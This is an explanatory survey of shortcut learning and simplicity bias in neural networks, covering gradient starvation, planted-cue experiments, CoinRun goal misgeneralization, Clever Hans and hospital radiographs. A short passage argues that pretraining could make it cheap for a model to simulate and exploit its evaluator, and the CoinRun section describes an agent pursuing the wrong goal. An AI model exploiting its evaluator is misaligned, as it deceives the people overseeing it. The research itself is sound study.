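Real training improves a random network step by step, rather than comparing finished rules on their overall simplicity and fit. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) derive a condition for a spurious cue to beat the intended feature at the start of training.

In the model, each label y is either +1 or −1. The intended feature always matches the label. The cue, a, is also +1 or −1 and matches the label in a fraction α of the examples. The network adds the outputs of two separate parts, one that receives only the intended feature and one that receives only the cue. The number β_c measures how far a training step on one example moves the intended part's output on other examples, and β_s measures the same for the cue part.

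At the start, the network's average output is zero, which favors neither label, so every example pushes the output toward its own label with the same average force, 1/2. In the intended part, these pushes reinforce one another because the feature always matches the label, so that part's output moves toward the right label at a rate of β_c/2.

A fraction α of the examples pushes the cue part of the network toward following the cue, and the remaining 1 − α pushes it the other way, for a net push of α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1. The cue part's output moves in the direction of the cue at a rate of β_s(2α − 1)/2.

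Where the cue and the label agree, the two rates add up. On counterexamples the two parts pull in opposite directions, and the network starts moving toward the wrong answer if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

The left side multiplies something like the cue's availability by a measure of its predictivity. At α = 0.95 the factor 2α − 1 is 0.9, so the cue wins if it is more than 1.11 times as strong as the intended feature. At α = 0.75 it has to be more than twice as strong, and at α = 0.5 it can't win at any strength. The condition doesn't include the number of examples, so collecting more data with the same mix doesn't change which feature leads at the beginning, though it can change which solution has the lowest total cost.

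This fits the network's early reliance on the background in Waterbirds. Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet50 on the same dataset and, every few epochs (passes through the training data), recorded its output for the whole image, for the bird alone and for the background alone. For landbirds on land, the largest group, its response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird.

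The derivation depends on strong assumptions. It treats the network as infinitely wide, so its way of responding to examples stays fixed during training (the neural tangent kernel regime). It also assumes that the two parts share no parameters, although in a real network the same units may respond to both bird and lake. The result covers only an initial period of unspecified length, and a network can rely on the cue at first and learn the intended solution later.

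The simplest version also gives every example the same feature strengths. In a more general version, strengths vary across examples, so a network can get some counterexamples right early while it moves toward the wrong answer on others. For example, a blurred bird on a vivid lake would be harder to classify than a clear bird on a dull lake.

Fazla and Hashemi checked the condition on a small linear model and found that the losses on counterexamples changed where predicted. But β in this check is the size of each input, whereas in the proof it is the strength of the response, which in a linear model grows with the square of the input. Under the proof's definition, the cue's input would have to be only 1.05 times as large at α = 0.95, not 1.11 times. The check is therefore better evidence for the general pattern than for the exact threshold.

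### Gradient starvation

Whether a network learns the intended feature after it has learned the cue depends on how much training signal the examples still provide. Learning a strong feature can reduce the errors that would have driven the network to learn a weaker one, which is known as gradient starvation. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where frequent features slow down the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea for features that differ in strength.

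The mechanism comes from cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classification. When there are two labels, each example pushes on the network in proportion to the probability the network still gives the wrong label. That probability is 0.5 when the network favors neither label. Once a cue has brought it down to 0.01, the push is fifty times weaker, so the network learns little more about the intended feature from that image, even though the feature is still there.

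Pezeshki and colleagues say that feature i starves feature j if making i stronger reduces the network's response to j at the end of training. In symbols, this means dz_j/d(s_i²) < 0, where s_i is the strength of feature i and z_j is the final response to feature j. They prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker when the training examples mix the two slightly. Their proof, like Fazla and Hashemi's, assumes a very wide network and two classes.

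They also show the effect in a small experiment with two crescents of points in a plane, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a line just fitted between the classes. Now the network used only the horizontal position, which was enough to separate the classes, although the vertical position was as informative as before. Its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Training for longer didn't bring the curve back, and neither did standard regularization methods, another optimizer or a different architecture.

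Pezeshki and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that learns to read the arrows makes no mistakes on the book, so training does not push it to learn chess. They think learning the arrows would do no harm if the network also learned the game. Because the arrows are always right, they are the kind of shortcut that, in the description-length account, remains preferred however much data is added. Gradient starvation may explain how gradient descent arrives at the same result.

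The theory also suggests a remedy. Pezeshki and colleagues add a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that the examples stop affecting its training. On a set of digits with misleading colors, this raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, while a network trained on gray versions of the images reached 73.0%. The network trained with the penalty still learned the color, and when shown blank colored images, it followed the color as consistently as before. But it was less confident, so the shape of a digit could outweigh the color when both were present.

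This experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about simplicity. The researchers used the test data to choose the settings for each method, as they acknowledge. And the color matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images, while the digit did so in only 75%, because the dataset's designers had made a quarter of the labels wrong. Any learner that fitted these data well would have relied on the color, with or without a preference for simple features.

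Gradient starvation can also suppress shortcuts, if the intended feature is the strongest one. Pezeshki and colleagues note that when the dominant feature is also reliable in new data, starving the other features keeps the network from overfitting.

### A cue with rare exceptions

If a cue is right 95% of the time, a network that relies on it will be confidently wrong on the other 5% of examples. Each of those examples gives the network a training signal of nearly the maximum strength. Are there enough of them to teach it the intended solution?

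*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) answers this for one artificial task. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a function called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is a cue that matches the label except in a fraction λ of the examples, and the remaining numbers are noise. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyze a network with one hidden layer, trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent with new examples at every step. Unlike Fazla and Hashemi, they let the network's internal features change during training, as happens in practice.

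The network provably learns to follow the cue if the cue is wrong rarely enough. After roughly as much training as a network needs to learn XOR without the cue, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue is right and 0% where it is wrong.

The proof follows the weights through training. In a very short first phase, the weights on the cue line up so that every hidden unit pushes the output in the cue's direction. They then grow exponentially. The weights that would detect XOR can also grow exponentially, but their head start is smaller by a factor of about the square root of d, so they fall far behind. For the rest of training, which is most of it, the network is already confident about the typical example, so the gradients shrink and the XOR weights almost stop growing. This is much the same mechanism as gradient starvation, but in a network that can learn its own features.

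The theorem's main restriction is that λ must shrink faster than 1/log(d) as the inputs get longer. It therefore covers cues whose exceptions become vanishingly rare, but not a cue that is wrong a fixed 5% of the time. In simulations with d = 100 and ten hidden units, the network did learn XOR when exceptions were common enough. The weights on the cue first grew and then shrank, and several units learned XOR at around step 500. Other units kept responding to the cue, so the network never fully unlearned it.

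LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyze a simplified model with a single unit. Once the cue has settled, the XOR feature grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the fraction of examples that are exceptions. The rate is about 0.28 when 5% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so XOR would need roughly three times as long to overtake the cue at 1%. They leave a full proof for this case open, but the simplified model suggests that having only a few percent of exceptions can delay the intended solution without preventing it.

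XOR also shows how much a network's bias can differ from a bias toward short descriptions. With 100 numbers, identifying the cue takes about 7 bits, and identifying the pair that determines the label takes about 12. If the cue is wrong 10% of the time, correcting its errors takes 0.47 bits per example, so a learner that minimized description length would switch to XOR after a few dozen examples at most. LaBonte and Muthukumar plot a training run that also has 100 inputs and 10% exceptions. Although each step used 5,000 new examples, the XOR feature was still heavily suppressed in the final phase.

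### Simplicity depends on the learner

XOR is hard for that network because of how it works, and different functions are hard for other networks. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied untrained networks with random parameters, as Valle Pérez and colleagues had done, but varied the networks' components. They measured complexity by how rapidly the output fluctuates as the input changes, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compresses. The three measures agreed closely.

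Networks with ReLU activations, which pass positive signals on unchanged and set negative ones to zero, almost always produced simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. Networks with tanh or sine activations produced much more complex functions when the researchers added layers or enlarged the weights. Layer normalization and residual connections, two standard parts of modern networks, favored simple functions, while multiplying internal signals together, as the attention layers in language models do, favored complex ones.

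Teney and colleagues built a network with no preference between slow and rapid fluctuations. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise, and they found it practically useless after training. They conclude that simplicity bias comes from particular design choices, which probably became popular because they suit real data.

If so, changing a network's design should change which solution it finds in the same data, and they tested this too. They placed handwritten digits next to a colored band and trained small networks to output a number that could be predicted equally well from the digit or the intensity of the color. They varied a constant that multiplied the input to each activation function. With tanh, sine and similar activations, a small constant made the untrained network's functions simple, and the trained network relied on the color. Accuracy on the digit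 was highest at intermediate values of the constant and fell at larger ones.

This is better evidence than the misleading colors in Pezeshki and colleagues' experiment, because here the shortcut was no more predictive than the intended feature. But choosing the right constant requires knowing which feature you want. The right level of complexity also isn't always enough. On a separate arithmetic task, some activations failed however carefully the researchers tuned the constant.

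Most of these networks were small. Teney and colleagues also examined GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, but only before training, when its parameters were random. It produced fairly repetitive text, and changing its activation function made the text more or less complex, much as in the small networks. This suggests that large language models get their bias from the same components, but the experiment didn't test which shortcuts a trained model tends to use.

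Pretraining also changes what is simple. In Marty and colleagues' account, L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe a rule to a particular learner, so whatever the learner already knows adds nothing to it. They suggest that pretraining on varied data shortens the description of the intended solution, so that it wins with fewer examples, though they didn't test this. In the earlier illustration, if pretraining reduced the intended solution's description from 5,000 bits to 800, it would beat the 95% shortcut after about 1,050 examples instead of 15,700.

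Pretraining can make exploits simpler too. A language model pretrained on human writing learns a lot about people, including what impresses them and what they tend to overlook. If that knowledge reduced the bits needed to simulate the evaluator from 20,000 to 200, the simulation would save more bits than it adds after about 1,400 examples instead of 141,000. This is Steven Byrnes's argument about capable systems, expressed in bits. The theory doesn't determine whether pretraining helps the intended solution or the exploit more. To find out, researchers would have to measure how many examples a pretrained model needs to learn each of them.

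## Controlled experiments with planted cues

The theory makes predictions about features whose simplicity and reliability are known. Nobody knows either for the features in an ordinary collection of photographs, so researchers test the predictions on data they build themselves. They choose two or more features that each predict the label, and they set how simple each one is and how often it matches the label. After training a network on this data, they test it on inputs where the features indicate different labels.

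Suppose a network is trained only on red circles, labeled 1, and blue squares, labeled 2. Color and shape predict the label equally well. If the network then labels a blue circle 2, it used color, and if it labels it 1, it used shape. You can also shuffle one feature among the test inputs so that it no longer predicts the label. If accuracy drops to the level of guessing, the network depended on that feature, and if accuracy doesn't change, the network ignored it.

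### Features that are equally reliable

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined handwritten digits from MNIST to photographs from CIFAR-10. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Either half is enough to identify the class, but a zero and a one are much easier to tell apart than a car and a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet50, learned to classify the combined images perfectly. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the images, the networks' scores were no longer related to the class. When they shuffled the photographs instead, the scores hardly changed. Yet one of the four networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs to learn from.

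That figure also means the photographs were a slightly worse guide in practice, which might explain some of the preference. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem with artificial data, in which each input was a list of 50 numbers. A single cutoff on one of the numbers separated the two classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cutoffs. Every number predicted the label perfectly, and counting the cutoffs measures simplicity in a way that doesn't depend on what any network does. The networks used the number with one cutoff and ignored the other 49. They did the same when there were 249 banded numbers. When the researchers removed the simple number, networks trained on the same amount of data learned the banded ones and classified everything correctly.

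Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, looked for signs of such preferences inside the network. They created images that varied in shape, texture and color, and tested how well a linear classifier could read each feature from the network's internal signals. In an untrained network, color was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two of the features each predicted the label perfectly. After training, color was still easier to read than shape, and shape was still easier to read than texture, so readability in the untrained network predicted which feature the trained network would favor. The less favored feature sometimes became harder to read than it had been before training, even though it predicted every label.

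This method measures what a network represents, which may differ from what it uses. The order also depends on how the researchers drew the images. Networks trained on ordinary photographs often rely more on texture than on shape.

A year later, in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) estimated the complexity of each cue. Their images showed simple objects whose color, size, shape and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional one and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses attention to relate them. All three relied on color more than on any other cue. The fully connected network and the transformer relied on it so heavily that their accuracy on the other cues was one in three, the same as guessing. The convolutional network also used the other cues to some extent.

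To estimate complexity, the researchers trained convolutional networks of different sizes on one cue at a time and looked for the smallest that could fit the training labels with less than 1% error. Color required about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation required more than 273,000. The convolutional network had preferred the cues in the same order. This is encouraging, but four cues have only 24 possible orders, so a chance match is possible.

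These cues differed by thousands of parameters in a small network, so we can infer little from the result about whether the 50-parameter saving in Carlsmith's estimate would matter.

Scimeca and colleagues also found signs that color solutions occupy much more of the space of possible parameters. They took networks that each relied on one cue, disturbed their parameters and retrained them on the ambiguous images. Networks that had used color returned to it even after large disturbances, while networks that had used another cue drifted toward color. This fits Valle Pérez and colleagues' explanation of simplicity bias, which is that random parameters produce simple functions far more often than complex ones. The fit was imperfect, because shape solutions withstood larger disturbances than size solutions even though shape was the more complex cue.

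### Simple features that are sometimes wrong

When two cues predict the labels equally well, a network that relies on the simpler one loses no accuracy on data like its training data. More surprisingly, a network will rely on a simple cue even when doing so causes extra errors.

Shah and colleagues changed their artificial data so that the simple number predicted only 95% of the labels, while each of the other numbers, now with seven bands, still predicted all of them. They tried many combinations of training settings and kept those that did best on held-out data, but the networks reached only about 95% accuracy on new inputs. Shuffling all the banded numbers did not change accuracy, while shuffling the simple one reduced it to 50%. Without the simple number, the same kinds of network learned the banded ones and reached 100%.

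The networks' training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had fitted most of the cases where the simple number was wrong. Since they ignored the banded numbers on new inputs, they had probably memorized those cases. By memorizing, a large network can therefore eliminate the errors that would otherwise have pushed it to learn the better feature.

Hermann and Lampinen found a similar trade-off with 32-bit inputs. The first half of each input contained an easy feature, which a single layer could extract, and the second half contained a difficult one, which required an exclusive-or computation. The difficult feature was right 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy one even when it was right only 80% of the time.

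However, they trained on only 256 examples. By the description-length calculation, 90% accuracy rather than 80% saves about 65 bits over that many examples. A learner that avoided complicated rules only because it had so little evidence might make the same choice, and might choose differently with more data. This explanation is less plausible for the networks of Shah and colleagues, because they had enough data to learn the complex features perfectly.

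### Availability is not the same as simplicity

In all these experiments the preferred feature was simple, but it may have had other advantages. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) independently varied a feature's predictivity (how often it is right about the label) and its availability (how prominent it is). They took two hidden numbers that each partly predicted the label, multiplied each by a constant, and mixed them into a list of 100 inputs. A larger constant makes a feature more available without changing its predictivity.

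Even the statistically best classifier would give some weight to the less predictive of two useful features, so the researchers calculated how much it would rely on each feature and counted only additional reliance as bias. When each feature predicted the correct label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more prominent one. If it was prominent enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased. Networks without nonlinear activation functions were nearly unbiased, but one hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce the bias.

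The same thing happened with pictures of a circle and a square, where the color of each shape helped predict the label. ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, relied too much on the circle when the circle was larger, even if its color was the less reliable predictor.

The rule "go by the circle's color" is no shorter when the circle is large, so a preference for short descriptions can't explain why size matters. Networks seem to favor the features that most easily change their outputs at the start of training. Simple features often have this advantage, and Hermann and colleagues found more bias when they hid the intended feature behind extra nonlinear layers. But a feature can also have this advantage because it is large, bright or repeated across the image.

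They then returned to Waterbirds and built versions in which the bird matched the label in 99% of images, while varying how often the background did. As the background became more reliable, accuracy on images where the bird and background indicated different labels fell much faster than it would have for an ideal classifier. Accuracy on these images improved when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or took away the background's color. Networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, showed the same effects. This suggests that networks rely on the background partly because it fills most of the picture.

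Availability and predictivity are easier to separate when the experimenter sets both. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability from a network and finds that it rises as a cue becomes more strongly correlated with the label, so such estimates may partly measure predictivity. In Waterbirds, the greater number of landbirds also acted as a shortcut, and the measure could miss a shortcut that the network learned after another.

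### Changing how strong the bias is

If simplicity bias causes shortcuts, weakening it should make them less common. Teney and colleagues had already changed which feature a network used by changing its activation functions. *To Use or not to Use Muon*, by Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), changes the optimizer instead. Muon is a recent alternative to SGD that many engineers, including those who trained the language model DeepSeek-V4, have adopted for its speed.

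The parameters in each layer of a network form a matrix, and an SGD step usually changes that matrix much more in some directions than in others, so the network learns the strongest features first. Muon rescales each step to change the matrix by about the same amount in every direction the step affects, and the network learns strong and weak features together. In the theory for simple linear networks, training with Muon lacks SGD's gradual progression from simple to complex solutions.

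Dragutinović and colleagues added a single pixel to each MNIST image, at a position that revealed which digit the image contained. The digit and the pixel both predicted every label. At the pixel's original brightness, a convolutional network trained with SGD relied on the digit alone for much longer than one trained with Muon. After training, when the digit and the pixel pointed to different answers, the SGD network followed the digit more often, and the Muon network followed the pixel more often.

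The researchers then made the pixel brighter, and eventually the ranking reversed. SGD favors the strongest feature, which helped when that was the digit but hurt once it was the pixel. Muon then did better because it learned the digit alongside the pixel. Earlier papers had claimed that SGD's simplicity bias makes it more prone to spurious cues than Adam, another common optimizer, or Muon. These results suggest that which optimizer is more prone to them depends on the data.

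The researchers ranked the optimizers at different brightness levels by comparing them at the point in training when each did best on digits without the pixel. An engineer who didn't know about the pixel couldn't choose that point. The comparison therefore shows what each optimizer can learn during training, not how a finished model would behave.

SGD tended to learn strong features first here, rather than favoring rules with short descriptions. While the pixel was faint, SGD favored the handwriting, although a rule that reads one pixel for each digit is much shorter to describe.

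Weakening the bias also hurt generalization when there was no spurious cue. In another experiment, a small linear network had to translate between seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, with the same underlying rule for every combination. It was trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations. With SGD, it learned the shared rule and also handled the other 35. With a simplified version of Muon, it learned the 14 combinations separately and did badly on the rest.

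Chang and colleagues tried to vary the bias in CLIP, a much larger model than any of these. They gave some versions smoother activation functions and rescaled the internal signals in others. They count a higher ratio of sensitivity to coarse detail over sensitivity to fine detail as a stronger bias, and smoothing raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42 in one version. A stronger bias helped models with images unlike the training data and made them more resistant to attacks computed on a different model. Vision transformers needed less strengthening than convolutional networks, and sometimes did best with a weaker bias than they started with.

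These results don't fit the view that a stronger bias always makes shortcuts worse. But Chang and colleagues planted no cues, so we can't tell whether the adjusted models relied less on spurious features or improved for some other reason.

### Pretrained language models

Pretraining can change which features are available to a language model, and in experiments it has shifted models toward using the intended feature. In *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), Alex Warstadt and colleagues gave models sentences that could be classified equally well by a surface feature or a grammatical one. For example, the sentences in one class might all contain the word "the" and also have a main verb ending in "-ing". The test sentences had only one of the two features.

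The researchers pretrained versions of the RoBERTa model on between a million and a billion words, and compared them with the original, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. Models could represent the grammatical features after fairly little pretraining, but needed far more before they preferred to use them. Only the original RoBERTa chose the grammatical rule with some regularity.

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021), Charles Lovering and colleagues studied what determines whether a model uses the intended feature or a spurious one. They measured how easily they could extract each feature from a pretrained model, using a method based on description length. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a specific task) and varied how many examples showed the spurious feature without the intended one. Extractability and the number of these counterexamples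 together predicted which feature the model would use. The model needed only a few counterexamples to use the intended feature if that feature was easy to extract, but many more if it was hard.

This supports Marty and colleagues' suggestion that pretraining reduces the data a model needs to learn the intended solution instead of the shortcut. But both experiments used models that are small by current standards and features that linguists chose because grammar ought to matter.

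### An agent that runs right

Planted cues can also mislead a system that learns from rewards, even when the rewards are correct. The coin-collecting agent that Davis cited comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), who trained it on a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles. It earns 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

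When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and crossed obstacles but generally ran past the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Running past the coin earned the agent nothing, so it was not exploiting a faulty reward.

An agent that ignores the coin will still pick it up whenever the coin lies in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. From the success rate alone, a reader could easily think the agent was looking for the coin much of the time.

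Langosco and colleagues also found that the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values near the wall at the end of the level, and that whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The part that chooses actions had apparently learned to go right, while the part that estimates reward had learned to value the wall, so the same reward had produced two different shortcuts in one system.

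Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, and more variety helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which placing training coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in a level.

Variety was less effective in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues first kept the cheese in the upper right corner, and the agent learned to go to that corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and made the region larger. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

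A 2% rate of exceptions had a large effect in CoinRun, while the networks of Shah and colleagues never learned the better features even though the simple one was wrong 5% of the time. One possible reason is that a coin is easy to detect once detecting it helps, whereas the banded numbers were hard to learn. Those networks could also memorize their exceptions, which is harder in a game with many different levels.

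In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give a more general reason why a few exceptions may not be enough. Training always stops short of the best possible score by some margin. If the levels that distinguish the two goals are rare enough, an agent can fail all of them and still score within that margin. The paper proves that such an agent can count as well trained, but not that training will produce it, because the proof doesn't consider which goals are easier for a network to learn.

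One proposed method chooses training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. If the agent ignores the cheese and heads for the corner, the method will keep choosing levels where the cheese is away from the corner. In theory, an agent that does well under this method can't pursue the wrong goal in any level the method could have chosen. In experiments on small grid worlds, practical versions of the method failed less often than ordinary random training but still failed sometimes. The method also assumes that the reward is right in the rare levels where the intended and wrong goals lead to different behavior. If the reward is wrong there, extra training on those levels would reinforce the mistake.

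It is less certain that the CoinRun agent went right because of simplicity. Langosco and colleagues say only that going right appears easier to learn, and did not measure how complex either goal was for the network. They also point out that an agent may adopt a substitute goal because it provides more frequent feedback. In another of their games, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, and the agent learned to collect as many as it could. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect keys it did not need.

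### How common such cues are

Experimenters can remove or shuffle one feature and leave everything else alone, so they can show that a particular cue caused a network's mistakes. But because they planted the cue themselves, they can't learn from these experiments how often such cues appear in ordinary data. Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that spurious features in real data tend to be simple.

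In their combined images, the digit counts as the shortcut only if the designers wanted a classifier for cars and trucks. If they had wanted a digit classifier, the same networks would have learned the intended solution and ignored the irrelevant photographs.

Even a carefully constructed dataset can contain cues that nobody planted. Scimeca and colleagues repeated their experiment with photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well. The networks favored ethnicity, then gender, then age. But they classified new faces like those in training almost perfectly, which none of the three cues could explain. The researchers concluded that the networks were probably also using a feature that the dataset didn't label.

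## Examinations of models trained on real data

To learn whether shortcuts arise when nobody plants a cue, researchers examine what a model that scores well on ordinary data relies on. They may draw a heat map of the parts of the input that contributed most to an answer, remove part of the input to see whether the answer changes, or test the model on data from another source, such as a different hospital. These methods can show which cue a model uses but rarely why it uses that cue.

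### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Hans, that seemed to read, count and calculate, tapping out its answers with a hoof. A commission whose members included a veterinarian and a circus manager looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then worked out what the horse was doing, as he describes in *Clever Hans*.

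Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer. The horse, Hans, tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. To test addition, two people each whispered a number into his ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 when the experimenters repeated the same sums knowing the result.

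Hans therefore needed something from the questioner, and Pfungst used large blinders to test whether it was visual. Hans answered correctly in 89% of trials when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Smaller blinders had given confusing results because Hans kept trying to peer around them. In more than a third of the trials with smaller blinders, nobody could be sure whether he had seen the questioner, and he answered correctly in 72% of these uncertain trials. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see the questioner, which made it look as if Hans didn't need to see anyone.

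Pfungst then watched von Osten closely. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward a little, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Von Osten did not know he was doing this. Pfungst reports that anyone who knew the signals could make Hans give any answer they liked.

Hans got bread or carrots for correct answers, so tapping until von Osten's head moved earned him the same rewards as doing arithmetic would have. That rule is simpler than arithmetic, but a horse probably couldn't have learned arithmetic. The case shows that a learner will use an available cue, but not that it would choose the cue over an intended solution it could also learn. It also shows that a learner can depend on an evaluator without understanding him, since Hans only needed to know when von Osten's head moved, not what he believed or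 wanted.

Machine-learning researchers now call it a Clever Hans effect when a model gives right answers for the wrong reasons. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that this is the same as relying on a shortcut.

### A tag on horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers that both recognized horses well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network pretrained on other images. The other used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarizes the statistics of small image patches.

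The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to see what the classifiers relied on. It starts with a classifier's score for an answer and divides that score backward, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the score, and plotting them gives a heat map.

The deep network's heat map highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher-vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a small tag crediting their source. Hardly anyone had looked through the whole collection, and nobody had noticed that these tags marked horse pictures. When the researchers cut the tag off, the Fisher-vector classifier's confidence in "horse" fell sharply, while the deep network's answer barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector classifier switched from "car" to "horse". These changes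 are stronger evidence than the heat map because they show that the tag affected the answer.

The deep network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others. On aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network treated it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 kinds of object by hand. They found it later with a program that sorts heat maps into groups, each of which may represent a different way of reaching the same answer.

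Both classifiers had access to the tag, but only the Fisher-vector classifier relied on it. That classifier uses small patches, so it may recognize an identical piece of text more easily than horses in many poses, while the pretrained network may recognize horses easily. The two classifiers differ in both design and previous training, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The Fisher-vector result shows that other kinds of learner take shortcuts too, but it is poor evidence about simplicity bias in neural networks because the classifier isn't a deep network.

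### Shortcuts that later systems inherit

Many developers now start from a foundation model that has learned to represent images without task labels, and train a small classifier on its representations. If the foundation model relies on the wrong features, every classifier built on it may too. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such flaws with a version of relevance propagation that explains why a model treats two images as similar by finding pairs of regions, one from each image, that together raise the similarity.

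CLIP treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. SimCLR and BarlowTwins, two models that learn from images without captions, relied on the trucks themselves. Adding a logo to every truck picture lowered the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%. On pictures of fish, all three models responded to the people and largely ignored the fish. Keeping only pictures with people and rebalancing the classes lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% with BarlowTwins. These losses are moderate, so the classifiers must have used other features as well.

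Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to how the models learn than to the data. CLIP learned to match pictures with text, and writing in a picture often helps with that. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learned to match different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle is usually enough to match them. So the logo was more available than the truck because of CLIP's earlier training, not because it was simpler for every learner.

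Another of their cases can't be due to simplicity bias. A program for finding defective products compared each new photograph with stored pictures of intact ones and raised an alarm if even the closest matches were too different. It missed 4% of defects. The researchers then switched to a better method of resizing the images, which removed some fine detail, and the program missed 26%. It had been relying partly on fine detail in irrelevant parts of the picture. The program only stores images and measures distances, so its weakness came from the distance formula, not from a preference acquired in training.

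### Radiographs

Medical images are a natural test because hospitals differ in their equipment and patients. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it (0.5 for guessing).

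A network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Because of this difference, ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would give an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data without using any evidence from the lungs.

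The network did at least as well in Indiana as in each of the hospitals it was trained on. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. Its combined score was higher because it could also tell the two hospitals apart, which doesn't help rank patients within one hospital or at a new one. The network had learned something about pneumonia, but much less than the combined score suggested.

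Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by choosing training patients so that the two hospitals had different rates of pneumonia, while the overall rate stayed at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
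| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on patients from the hospitals it was trained on. When pneumonia was equally common at those hospitals, the performance gap between their patients and those in Indiana nearly disappeared. Performance in Indiana also seems to fall as the hospitals' pneumonia rates diverge, but those figures are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana images showed pneumonia.

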